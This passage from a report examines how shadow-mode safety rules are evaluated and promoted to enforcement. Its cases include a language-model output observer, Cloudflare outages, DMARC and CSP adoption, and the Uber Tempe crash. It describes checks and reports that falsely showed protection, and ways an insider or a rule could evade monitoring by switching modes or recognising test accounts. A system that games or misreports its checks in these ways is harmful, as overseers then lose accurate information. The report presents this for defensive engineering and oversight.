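In the first production run, on 29 June 2026, the check for repeated filler raised a false alarm on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately share. If the check had been enforced, the same alarm would have come back every day. Wu changed the check on 29 June to distinguish repeated ratings from repeated descriptive sentences, and confirmed that it still caught the six known examples. The observer then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July, without firing.

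Wu had written down three conditions for promotion before reading the shadow data:

1. No false alarm that keeps recurring remains unfixed.
2. The observer has made at least one confirmed catch, or it has not fired at all.
3. A day without alarms costs almost no calls to the language model.

On 24 July, Wu found that the observer met all three conditions, and he turned on enforcement the next day. Fixing the conditions early matters because whoever builds a detector usually wants to see it used, and could otherwise decide afterwards that the results were good enough.

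The second condition is lenient, however. An observer that reads nothing would never fire and would cost nothing, so it would satisfy all three conditions. The observer in Wu's system came close to this when, for five days, it scanned only three disabled jobs while its daily runs reported success. Wu argues that a quiet detector is safe to promote because it adds no noise, that waiting indefinitely for a real catch is itself a bias, and that changing one setting reverses the decision. This argument is reasonable for a component that only lowers a score and sends alerts, but it would be a poor one for a rule that brakes a car, because the first false alarm could cause a crash.

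By the 3/n calculation from earlier, 26 days without an alarm are consistent with a daily alarm probability of up to about 12%, or three to four alarms a month.

### Twelve days without a firing

Wu planned a 14-day enforcement window but counted only 12 days, from 27 July to 7 August. Wu excluded the first day because the software that records the mode was added partway through it, and the last day because the computer was off. The observer did not fire on any of the 12 days.

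Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

With no alarms, precision is 0 ÷ 0, and Wu's rules required reporting it as undefined. Reporting "no false positives" would have been true but could have led readers to believe that the observer had been tested and found accurate. The 12 days show that turning enforcement on didn't cause a large number of alarms, but not whether the observer would have caught a faulty text, because no one found a fault during that time that the observer could have detected.

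A later fault makes the lack of alarms weaker evidence that the system was working well. By 5 October, the log had 56 more daily records from enforcing mode, again with no alarms. But on 18 August, a person reading a nightly summary found an invented credibility label and a social-media source rated too highly. The observer had no check for either mistake. Wu's rules count a failure that a person finds first as a miss, so the log includes at least one day with a real fault and no alarm. Wu added a sixth check the same day, and it flagged both mistakes when run on the same summary.

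The paper's summary says that Wu froze the analysis rules before the enforcement window opened, but the paper itself dates them to 31 July, five days after the first enforcing run. According to the paper, nobody had yet read the window's data for analysis, although an audit had examined the observer on its first enforcing day. Since the observer never fired, the late date probably made little difference.

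The larger limitation is that Wu built the observer, operated the system it watched, labelled the test cases and judged the results. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the code and the incident reports and drafted the paper. The conditions fixed in advance limit how far Wu's hopes can affect the promotion decision, but they don't replace an outside reviewer. Wu has published the code, the labelled cases and the rules, so others can repeat the offline tests.

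### Evaluation that acts

Wu recorded ten faults in the observer itself, none of which it detected during normal operation. These faults and cases from other software show three ways the separation between evaluating a rule and enforcing it can fail: an evaluation can affect the live system, an enforced rule can have no effect, and people or programs can mistake a computed result for protection.

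In Wu's system, an operator could start the observer in a preview mode that should have left no trace, but these runs saved their scores and status to the production record. Automated tests, which ran on the production computer without a separate output folder, also added invented failures to the real score history roughly three times a day for about two months.

The invented entries did not block anything or reach a user, but they contaminated the data Wu was about to use to decide on the promotion. Wu found them when pulling that data. They were easy to exclude because they all had the same made-up date. Test entries with realistic dates would have been much harder to separate from real failures.

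The same kind of fault occurs inside a rule engine when a candidate limit adds to an active limit's counter, as described earlier. One-time actions carry a similar risk. Sasidharan and colleagues report that a spending rule in PayPal's gateway can pause a user at most once per budget period. If a rule in shadow mode recorded that pause as used, it could not pause the user if it were promoted to enforcement later in the same period. The gateway makes this less likely by separating the decision from its effects.

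A test can also trigger a hidden fault in a service that it calls. *FIRE* (2026) studies experiments that replay requests through new software while it is connected to production services. The paper's safeguards contain the damage from such a fault, but they do not prevent the replay from triggering it.

The best-documented case of a shadow rule that did harm is the 2019 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) explains how a firewall rule meant only to keep a log brought down the company's service worldwide. The rule looked for attacks that insert malicious scripts into web pages, and Cloudflare deployed it in "simulate" mode, its name for shadow mode.

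The rule contained a search pattern that could match the same text in a very large number of ways. When one attempt failed, the software went back and tried another. A simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 steps when 20 x's follow the equals sign, because the work grows roughly with the square of the length. On real requests, the rule used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic, and visitors got error pages.

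The outage lasted 27 minutes. The simulate setting worked as designed and kept the rule from blocking requests that matched it. But the rule ran on the same machines as the live service, which Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) lists as a contributor to the outage. Cloudflare had also mistakenly removed a limit on processor use some weeks earlier. The company released ordinary software in stages, but it let firewall rules reach every machine within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

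To stop the faulty rule, engineers had to turn off the whole firewall component at 14:07, and they restored it at 14:52. A rule that wasn't supposed to affect Cloudflare's customers therefore left them without the component's active rules for 45 minutes, although the company's other protections kept working.

Turning off a shadow evaluator can also be dangerous, as in a December 2025 outage described by Cloudflare (2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability, but an internal tool that evaluated new firewall rules did not support the larger buffer. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, the engineers switched it off everywhere at once.

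The switch correctly skipped the test rules. But a later piece of code still tried to read their results, which didn't exist, so it raised an error and the request failed. The mistake had been in the code for years but caused no failures because nobody had used that switch on a rule of this type. The live service depended on a component that everyone regarded as separate from it. Cloudflare's newer software, written in a language that prevents this kind of mistake, did not fail.

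### Enforcement that does not act

In the opposite fault, a rule stays in shadow mode after everyone believes it has been promoted. Wu found two examples, one just before the promotion and one just after.

The observer read its mode from a settings file, but the program that started it never loaded that file. Shadow mode had worked only because it was the default. Wu found the fault by tracing the path from the setting to the program before changing the setting to "on". Without that check, the observer would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely after the change, with no error message.

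That check did not catch the second fault. Each morning, the system gathers a list of problems and then asks a language model to score the day's output. On the first day of enforcement, the observer added its findings to the list only after the system had written the scoring request. The findings therefore could not change the score, although the daily report described them as integrated and affecting it. A code audit found the fault the same day.

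Neither fault would have been visible in the results. The observer did not fire on its first enforcing day or on the 12 counted days that followed, and on a day when it doesn't fire, the score is the same whether or not the switch is connected. Those 12 days don't confirm the repair either, because no real finding passed from the observer to the score during the window. The evidence that the link works comes from reading and testing the code.

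This fault is hardest to notice in a rule that rarely fires. Someone would probably spot a disconnected refund cap within days, when a $700 refund went through, but a disconnected emergency-braking rule could go unnoticed until the first time a driver needed it.

### Results that pass for protection

In the third failure, a person or program treats a rule's result as proof that protection is in place. The report that wrongly described the observer's findings as affecting the score led its reader to make this mistake.

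Other faults in the observer misled people in similar ways. If the language model rejected an alarm and was 90% confident that the text was sound, the report attached that figure to the alarm, making it look like 90% confidence in a fault. If the system failed to write a daily report, it still recorded the day's status as "ok". The observer also recognised only three failure codes, although jobs had come to use others. If every job failed one day with an unlisted code, the observer would have recorded no serious problems while a separate monitor raised the alarm.

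Programs can make this mistake too, because they often read only a status field. A second program that checks for "ok" will treat the missing report as a success. Similarly, a fraud system that relaxes its own checks whenever a refund rule reports that it is running must check the rule's mode as well as whether the rule produced a verdict.

Between August and September 2026, audits of the rest of Wu's system found several more checks that appeared to be working when they were not. One scan reported that it had found no leaked passwords or keys even when it had been unable to run. A weekly health check reported that the main AI model was working, but for three months it had tested the last backup model instead. A monitor for software updates had been in the documentation for four months but had never been installed. These checks were not in shadow mode, but they misled in the same way, because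 the operator saw evidence of an evaluation and assumed that it protected something.

### Who controls the switch

An attacker can exploit the weaknesses behind these accidents by changing a rule's mode instead of defeating the rule. Suppose an employee wants to approve improper refunds and has access to the refund tool's settings. Deleting the $500 cap would remove its entries from the log, which someone might notice. In shadow mode, the cap would stop blocking refunds but still evaluate each request and count matches, so a dashboard that shows only how often the rule fired would look normal.

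Access to the switch should therefore be at least as restricted as access to the rule. PayPal's gateway has some of the necessary controls, though Sasidharan and colleagues describe them for policy changes in general. A platform administrator usually has to approve a business unit's proposal for a new spending cap, and nobody may approve their own request. The gateway also writes each policy change and its record in a single transaction, so it cannot save one without the other.

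A record helps only if someone reads it and can trust it. In Wu's wider system, a program checked whether anyone had altered the audit log, but one of the system's faults was that the program still reported no problem if someone deleted the entire log. The alarm for a mode change should therefore go to a separate system that the person controlling the switch cannot edit.

Emergency switches need particular care because they must work quickly and apply everywhere. In 2019, Cloudflare's engineers could not reach theirs at first because the outage had also disabled the service they used to log in. Tighter access controls would have lengthened the delay. A company can partly resolve the conflict between speed and control by letting one person disable a rule at once, provided the change immediately alerts others and, as in Fairvisor, expires automatically.

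### Testing the boundary

Each of these faults has a test that could reveal it, and most of the tests are simple.

| Fault | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow rule affects the live system | Run the same requests with the rule present and absent | Anything differs apart from the rule's own log |
| A detector contributes nothing | Disable it and rerun a violation it should catch | The system still reports the violation, or never did |
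| An enforced rule has no effect | Commit a harmless, deliberate violation after promotion | The action goes through |
| Someone changes the mode unnoticed | Change it on purpose | No alert reaches an independent person |
| A report overstates what happened | Compare the reported count with a separate record | The two counts differ |

A comparison of the system with the shadow rule present and absent should cover decisions, stored data, messages sent and response times, since the rule can interfere through any of them. PayPal ran a similar comparison when it replaced its policy engine. Engineers ran the old and new engines side by side and checked that decisions were identical under every combination of engine and enforcement mode.

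The test requests have to resemble real ones. Before the 2019 outage, Cloudflare ran a large collection of requests through its firewall to check that the firewall blocked attacks and let harmless traffic pass. These tests took no longer than usual with the faulty rule included, so even comparing running times would not have revealed the fault. Afterwards, the company decided to measure each rule's performance, move to search software with guaranteed time limits, and release rules in stages except in emergencies. Given what happened in 2025, it would also make sense to test the removal of a shadow rule on a few machines first.

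Wu tested each of the six known examples with the relevant check turned off. The faulty text then had to pass as clean. If the observer still flagged it, something else was detecting the fault and the check might be useless. Wu adopted this practice after discovering that 67 automated checks in the same system had been running empty commands for months, and passing. The test shows that a check matters for a known example, but not that it will recognise a new one, and the observer missed all four new examples.

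After promoting the $500 cap, the shop can deliberately violate it by having a test account request $501, and confirm that the tool refuses. This would have exposed both of Wu's disconnected switches on the first day, whereas waiting for a real violation did not. Before promotion, the same request should produce a payment and a "would deny" entry. The shop can use an account that pays out no real money.

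A test request should take the same route as a customer's. Cloudflare has hundreds of tests that check its firewall from outside its network, and one of them raised the first alarm in 2019, three minutes after the faulty rule went out. In Wu's system, a critical alert was supposed to fire when a certain message appeared in a log. The monitored program had never written that message, but the alert's test passed because the test supplied the message itself.

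Repeating the deliberate violation every hour would also catch an attacker who moves the rule to shadow mode, although one who recognises the test account could make the tool refuse only that account. Varying the account and the amount makes this harder. Analysts also need the test requests to be marked so that they can remove them from the log afterwards, or the test will contaminate the evidence as Wu's did. The rule should not have access to the marks.

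The equivalent test for a car is to drive it at a soft target on a test track after each software update that changes the mode. This is much more expensive than sending a false refund request, and it can't be repeated on every customer's car, but the manufacturer can have each car report which mode its braking software is running in.

An alarm on mode changes that watches only the stored setting would have missed Wu's unconnected switch, because the setting would have been "on" while the observer remained in shadow mode. The running program has to report the mode it is using, and a separate monitor has to compare this with the mode the operator chose. This comparison would still have missed the findings that arrived too late to affect the score, because the observer was in enforcing mode. Testing the complete path requires a violation that goes all the way through to the final action.

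If the refund log contains 40 enforced denials, the tool should have returned 40 refusals and made none of those 40 payments. Wu adopted a rule that every reported number needs such a check after finding that a nightly summary listed 19 sources as analysed in depth, although four of them had never reached the language model. Wu also checked the first draft of the study, which listed eight faults in the observer, against the record of code changes and found two more.

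## Web and email security rules that stay in report-only mode

Wu promoted the observer after 26 quiet days, using conditions written down in advance, but many operators never promote their rules. Carmakers and AI companies can keep their mode settings private, while websites and email domains have to publish theirs so that browsers and mail servers can read them. Although websites and email domains are not autonomous systems, they are useful evidence because researchers can count millions of these settings and track how they change.

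### Two rules with a built-in shadow mode

A web page usually loads scripts from several sources, and an attacker who adds another script can steal what visitors type. A site can send a Content Security Policy (CSP) with its pages to tell the browser which scripts and other material it may load. Normally the browser blocks whatever the policy forbids. If the site sends the policy in report-only form, the browser loads everything and reports what it would have blocked. A site can send both forms at once to test a candidate policy while enforcing another.

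Email has a similar weakness, because anyone can put a bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) lets the owner of a domain publish a rule against this. The receiving server checks whether the message came from a server the owner has approved, or carries the owner's digital signature, and whether that result matches the sender's address that the reader sees. The rule also tells the server what to do with mail that fails:

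- **p=none:** take no action because of the failure.
- **p=quarantine:** put the message in the junk folder.
- **p=reject:** refuse the message.

The first setting is shadow mode. If the owner gives an address for reports, participating mail providers send a summary, normally once a day, of which messages passed and which failed.

### Why few sites appear to be testing

For *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) requested the home pages of the million most popular sites on the Tranco ranking. Of the 819,002 that responded, 170,057 enforced a Content Security Policy and 9,979 sent one in report-only form. There were about 17 enforced policies for every one in testing, which looks like a high rate of moving from testing to enforcement.

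The ratio is misleading because a site that tests a policy and gives up drops out of the count. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by following 10,000 highly ranked sites through the Internet Archive's stored copies. Of the 449 sites that had tested a policy for restricting content in report-only mode, 251 (56%) never enforced one in the period covered. The copies ran from 2012 to 2018, according to *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), so some of the 251 may have enforced a policy later.

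Many enforced policies also never needed a test, because they do something simpler than controlling scripts. HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey, *Security*, found a CSP on 21.9% of sites. The most common policy on mobile pages, at about 23% of the total, only tells the browser to use encrypted connections.

Other sites enforce a policy that can still let an attacker's scripts run. Among policies that restrict scripts, 92% contain a setting called "unsafe-inline", which generally lets the browser run any script written directly into the page. Browsers ignore the setting in some stricter policies, so the share of ineffective policies is somewhat below 92%. Weichselbaum and colleagues had already written a paper in 2016 on the insecurity of policies that whitelist approved sources.

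### About half of DMARC rules enforce nothing

DMARC surveys read the published rules from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, but cover different domains. Helme checked the same sites as for CSP. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) uses a research project's daily DNS snapshots of the million most popular domains. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans of the top 100,000 from April to December 2025.

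Three more surveys come from companies that sell email-security services: EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) and Chenard's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026). In the table, "enforcing" means quarantine or reject.

| Survey | Date | Domains examined | With a DMARC rule | Share of those enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 54,961 | 47% |
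| DMARCguard | February 2026 | 5.5 million | 1,670,975 | 42% |
| EasyDMARC | Early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | About 940,000 | 44% |
| Helme | June 2026 | 819,002 responding sites | 398,597 | 49% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | Top million | 458,467 | 47% |
| Chenard | August 2026 | 99,310 top domains | 57,691 | 64% |

The first and last rows cover similar numbers of popular domains but differ by 17 percentage points. Some of the gap may be real progress over 16 months, and some comes from different definitions. Länge and colleagues do not count a domain as enforcing if it leaves its subdomains unprotected, because an attacker can then forge mail from an invented subdomain such as support.example.com.

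Less popular domains enforce DMARC less often. DMARCguard's *DMARC Enforcement Gap* (2026) cites a crawl of 73.3 million domains in which 14.9% had a DMARC rule and 2.5% used the reject policy.

For many rules in monitoring mode, receiving servers check the mail but the owner never learns the result. Berezin found 90,746 domains, a fifth of those with a rule, whose record amounts to "p=none" with no address for reports. Berezin describes these as starter policies that someone copied to satisfy a checklist and never revisited.

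A few domain owners may also believe they are enforcing a policy when they are not. According to DNSAI's *From p=none to p=reject*, a misspelled policy value puts a domain into monitoring mode without any visible error. Länge and colleagues found 11 domains with an invalid value, such as "quarantinei", so the mistake is rare among popular domains.

### How often owners promote a DMARC rule

Daily scans can follow individual domains over time, which a single survey cannot do. On 1 April 2025, Länge and colleagues found 19,625 domains that monitored and collected reports. By 1 December, 1,257 of these had moved to at least quarantine for all mail and 968 to full rejection, together 11% of the original group, with reports still on.

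If owners kept promoting rules at that rate, half of the original group would still be monitoring after almost four years. The wait could well be longer, since owners who find promotion easy tend to do it first. The starting group also includes some domains that already enforced a rule on their main address and left only subdomains open, so the 11% does not measure only first promotions.

Some domain owners start enforcing a rule and then stop. Over the eight months, 80 domains went from monitoring to quarantine and back to monitoring, and another 185 went from no rule to quarantine and back to no rule. Länge and colleagues suspect that the second group reversed course because of too many false alarms, but their scans don't show why owners changed their settings.

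Other domain owners skip the shadow stage. Of 4,069 domains that began without a rule and later adopted one, about 37% started with quarantine or reject for all mail. The scans treat an unreachable domain as having no rule, so some of these apparent adoptions may be old rules that reappeared after a DNS fault.

### Why operators stop at monitoring

Roth and colleagues wrote to site operators, surveyed them, and concluded that many had given up on CSP because of its complexity, without realising that some of its protections are easy to deploy. According to Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security*, operators who do enforce CSP often keep "unsafe-inline" because to remove it they must know about every script on every page, including those that outside suppliers add, and a mistake can break the site. Helme runs Report URI, which sells a service for collecting CSP reports, so the company benefits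 if operators decide they need more data.

The reports can be hard to use. In an early experiment, report-only policies on four websites generated more than 10 million reports. *On the Content Security Policy Violations due to the Same-Origin Policy* (2016) mentions that some browser extensions alter a site's policy. Reports from those browsers then describe a policy the site never wrote.

DMARC reports have the same labelling problem as any shadow log. A failed check may mean that a criminal forged the message or that a payroll supplier's server is missing from the approved list. *BOD 18-01*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises domain owners to start with the services they know send mail for them and not to spend long analysing unauthorised ones.

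Some false alarms also never go away. Forwarding a message can make it fail the approved-server check, and some mailing-list software alters messages in a way that invalidates the signature. An owner who waits until no legitimate messages fail may therefore never start enforcing the rule.

There is some reason to fear losing legitimate mail. In *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, Hager and Petrlic (2026) sent 109,649 correctly authenticated emails to Microsoft and Google accounts over four months. When the sending domain used Amazon's DNS service and a standard 2,048-bit signing key, 8–9% of the signature checks ended in a temporary error, compared with 0.1–0.2% with Cloudflare's DNS service. The errors occurred only at Microsoft, and Hager and Petrlic trace them to its handling of long DNS responses. A message can still pass DMARC through the other check,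 SPF. But when they examined mail that real companies had had rejected, the DMARC reports did not show the cause, so a domain owner could study the reports carefully and still not find the fault.

There is less evidence about who is responsible for the decision. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) reports interviews about slow adoption and draws attention to large organisations with many dependent services, but it covers only nine administrators. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, commented on Berezin's article that he feared quarantine would make his delivery problems worse and that he had no time to process the reports. Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) lists protections that have "stalled without active ownership", but this is an inference from the counts, since the crawl did not collect data on who owned each setting.

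### What happened when the US government required rejection

On 16 October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 to civilian federal agencies. It gave them 90 days to publish at least p=none with an address for reports, and one year to reach p=reject. Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and then report progress monthly, and DHS scanned their domains to check compliance.

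The guidance suggests a gradual rollout in 13 steps. The owner monitors all mail, then quarantines 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and finally 100% of the mail that fails, and then rejects failing mail at the same percentages. This is a canary rollout, but it gives weak protection against an attacker, who can send twice as many forged messages if the rule covers only half of them.

When DHS announced the directive, 20% of federal domains had a DMARC rule of any kind, according to Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline*. A year later, three security companies published different estimates of compliance:

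- Agari found 851 of 1,144 domains (74%) at reject, as SecurityWeek (2018) reported.
- Proofpoint found 60.5% of 1,311 domains compliant, and also required a valid list of approved servers.
- Valimail's *Half of Federal Agencies on Track with DHS Email Requirement* counted 655 of 1,315 domains (50%) a week before the deadline.

Even the lowest figure is a large change for one year. But 63% of the compliant domains in Valimail's count were not used for email, so enforcing the rule on them carried little risk of blocking legitimate messages. The domains that missed the deadline were mostly harder cases. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* reports 278 noncompliant domains, all but 28 of which sent mail.

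The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the whole directive, which also covered web encryption. By May 2019, agencies had completed each requirement on 83% to 99% of their domains, according to GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020). Only six of 83 agencies had met every requirement by the October 2018 deadline. By May 2019, three more had done so, but three had fallen out of compliance. One obstacle outside the agencies' control was that more than 50 of them relied on email suppliers that did not let them switch off an outdated form of encryption.

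### What happened when mail providers accepted monitoring

Google and Yahoo also set a deadline, but for a weaker setting. From 2024, they required anyone sending 5,000 or more emails a day to their users to have a DMARC rule set to at least p=none (Dyba, 2024, *Google and Yahoo's New Email Requirements and Recommendations*). Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025. The providers applied their rules leniently at first, and Google moved to stricter enforcement only in November 2025 (Proofpoint, 2025).

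In EasyDMARC's surveys, the share of the top 1.8 million domains that publish a valid DMARC rule rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. Berezin reports that publication jumped after the 2024 requirements with no matching rise in enforcement, and that the share of domains enforcing their rule fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July 2026 count.

The share of domains that enforce their rule can fall even if no owner switches enforcement off. Suppose 50 of 100 domains with a rule enforce it. If three more begin to enforce while 20 newcomers publish p=none, the number enforcing rises to 53, but the share drops from 50% to 44%. The scans by Länge and colleagues fit this pattern of slow growth, with the share of all domains that had full rejection and reporting rising from 13.1% to 14.8% in eight months.

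The contrast between the two policies suggests that operators tend to stop at the setting they are required to use. It does not isolate the effect of a deadline, because both policies had one. Federal agencies also had a central authority that scanned their domains and offered help, and they owned many domains that sent no mail. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) calls a binding mandate the strongest observed predictor of rapid uptake, but does not test this against other explanations. A fair test would randomly assign similar organisations to different requirements.

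The counts also record only settings, so they don't show how many forged or legitimate messages the federal rules stopped. Some of the promotions made to meet the deadline could have been mistakes.

### What carries over to vehicles and agents

A monitor that never acts can easily satisfy a requirement to have a safety monitor. A regulator or customer who wants a refund cap to block refunds above the limit should therefore require enforcement and test it. A team that reports how many of its rules are active should also report what those rules block, because a refund cap of $1 million counts as enforced even if it blocks almost no refunds.

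To avoid the same problem as the domains with no address for reports, teams also need to give each candidate rule a person who reads its log and a date for deciding whether to enforce it. A company can then list how long each rule has been in shadow mode, which is more informative than the number of rules in each mode on a given day.

If a braking rule still causes false alarms on the decision date, the team should be free to revise or abandon it instead of enforcing it. BOD 18-01 required enforcement, which was reasonable because a false alarm usually meant a lost email. The federal approach suits simple prohibitions better. If a refund agent never has a legitimate reason to change a customer's password, a team can confirm this from a short log and then block the action, much as an agency can reject all mail from a domain that sends none.

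The 56% of sites that never enforced a CSP and the 11% of domains that promoted a DMARC rule in eight months do not predict what a carmaker will do. Thousands of separate owners made those choices, many with little time or expertise, while a carmaker can have one team decide for a whole fleet.

DMARC reports are also a better guide to what enforcement would do than a driving log is. Rejecting one message does not usually change whether the next legitimate message passes its check, whereas braking changes what the car's sensors measure afterwards. CSP falls between the two because, in report-only mode, a forbidden script can run and load further scripts, each with its own report. Under enforcement, the browser would block the first script, so the others would never load.

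## The Tempe crash and a braking decision that was withheld

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard at that point.

The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency.

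| Seconds before impact | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 mph | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
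| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The suppression ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

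The car slowed slightly before the impact, mainly because its route turned right just ahead. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lanes, treated unknown objects as stationary, and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

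### How the software withheld braking

Uber had set two limits on automatic braking. The car could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what its brakes could achieve on that road. Its deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s² per second (a jerk limit of 5 m/s³), so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit.

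When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a nonexistent hazard. The operator received no alert when the suppression began.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes two possible responses after that second. If braking as hard as its limits allowed would now avoid the collision, the car braked that hard. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and did not brake that hard just to make the crash less severe.

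These definitions made the first response unlikely in a real emergency. Suppression began only when the car could not avoid a collision within its limits, and a second later the car would be even closer to the person. It could then brake up to those limits only if the situation had eased, for example because the person had moved away or the software had corrected an error. Otherwise, the design left emergency braking to the operator.

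Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed unnecessary braking, or how often the software detected emergencies that did not exist.

### Volvo's own braking system

The XC90 came with a Volvo system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car, but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's command over the other's if both sent one.

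Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. Volvo also specified its pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have started. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a test track with the same car model and speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

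The Volvo system was not in shadow mode either. Uber's software had deactivated it, so it recorded nothing during the trip and investigators had to use a simulation to estimate what it would have done. Running it with its brake commands disconnected would have removed the conflict over the brakes and could have provided a warning, but Uber would still have had to solve the radar interference.

### What the first accounts got wrong

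The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, gave a simpler account than the final report. It said that the system first detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact and recognized the emergency at 1.3 seconds, and it defined emergency braking as deceleration above 6.5 m/s². It repeated Uber's statement that such braking was not enabled while the computer was in control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report describes a system that suppressed braking for one second, followed this with a conditional response, and alerted the operator too late to help.

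News reports then treated Uber's restriction on its own software and the deactivation of Volvo's system as the same thing. Fortune (2018) reported that the software had recognised the need for emergency braking but that Uber disables Volvo's braking system in autonomous mode, as if that explained why the car did not brake. The Los Angeles Times attributed the failure to stop to a disabled automatic braking system. The restriction and the deactivation were separate, and reversing either would have left the other in place.

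Later accounts contain mistakes too. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the system alerted the operator when the suppression began, but the alert sounded a second later. A survey of AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), still summarises the design as "emergency braking was disabled". An engineer who relied on that summary might look for a switch to turn on and miss the rule against braking to reduce a crash's severity.

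### How much the one-second delay mattered

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash under Uber's other limits. The author, not the NTSB, calculated the following estimates. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and had about 22 m left.

If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph.

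But the car could not brake that hard immediately because of the jerk limit. If deceleration builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, after t seconds the car has travelled 19.3t − (5/6)t³ metres and its speed is 19.3 − 2.5t² m/s. It covers the 22 m in about 1.22 seconds and is still moving at 15.6 m/s, or 35 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
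| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, roughly the most the brakes could achieve | The car stops after about 21 m |

The 35 mph figure is slightly too high because the car was already slowing for its turn at about 1 m/s². If braking had built up from that deceleration, the impact speed would have been about 31 mph. The estimates also leave out Herzberg's movement. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, long enough for a person to walk roughly half a metre, so she might have been hit less directly or not at all.

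Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, estimated after the preliminary report that emergency braking would have stopped the car inches short of her or just touching her. His post, *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, assumed hard braking over the whole remaining distance, as in the last row of the table. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, on the same blog, acknowledges that a gentle impact would have required instant decision and braking, which the car did not have.

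Recognising the danger earlier would have helped more. Braking within Uber's original limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 44.6 mph, and it still had that much room until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. If it had also predicted that she would keep crossing, it could have stopped the car without declaring an emergency.

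### What Uber changed

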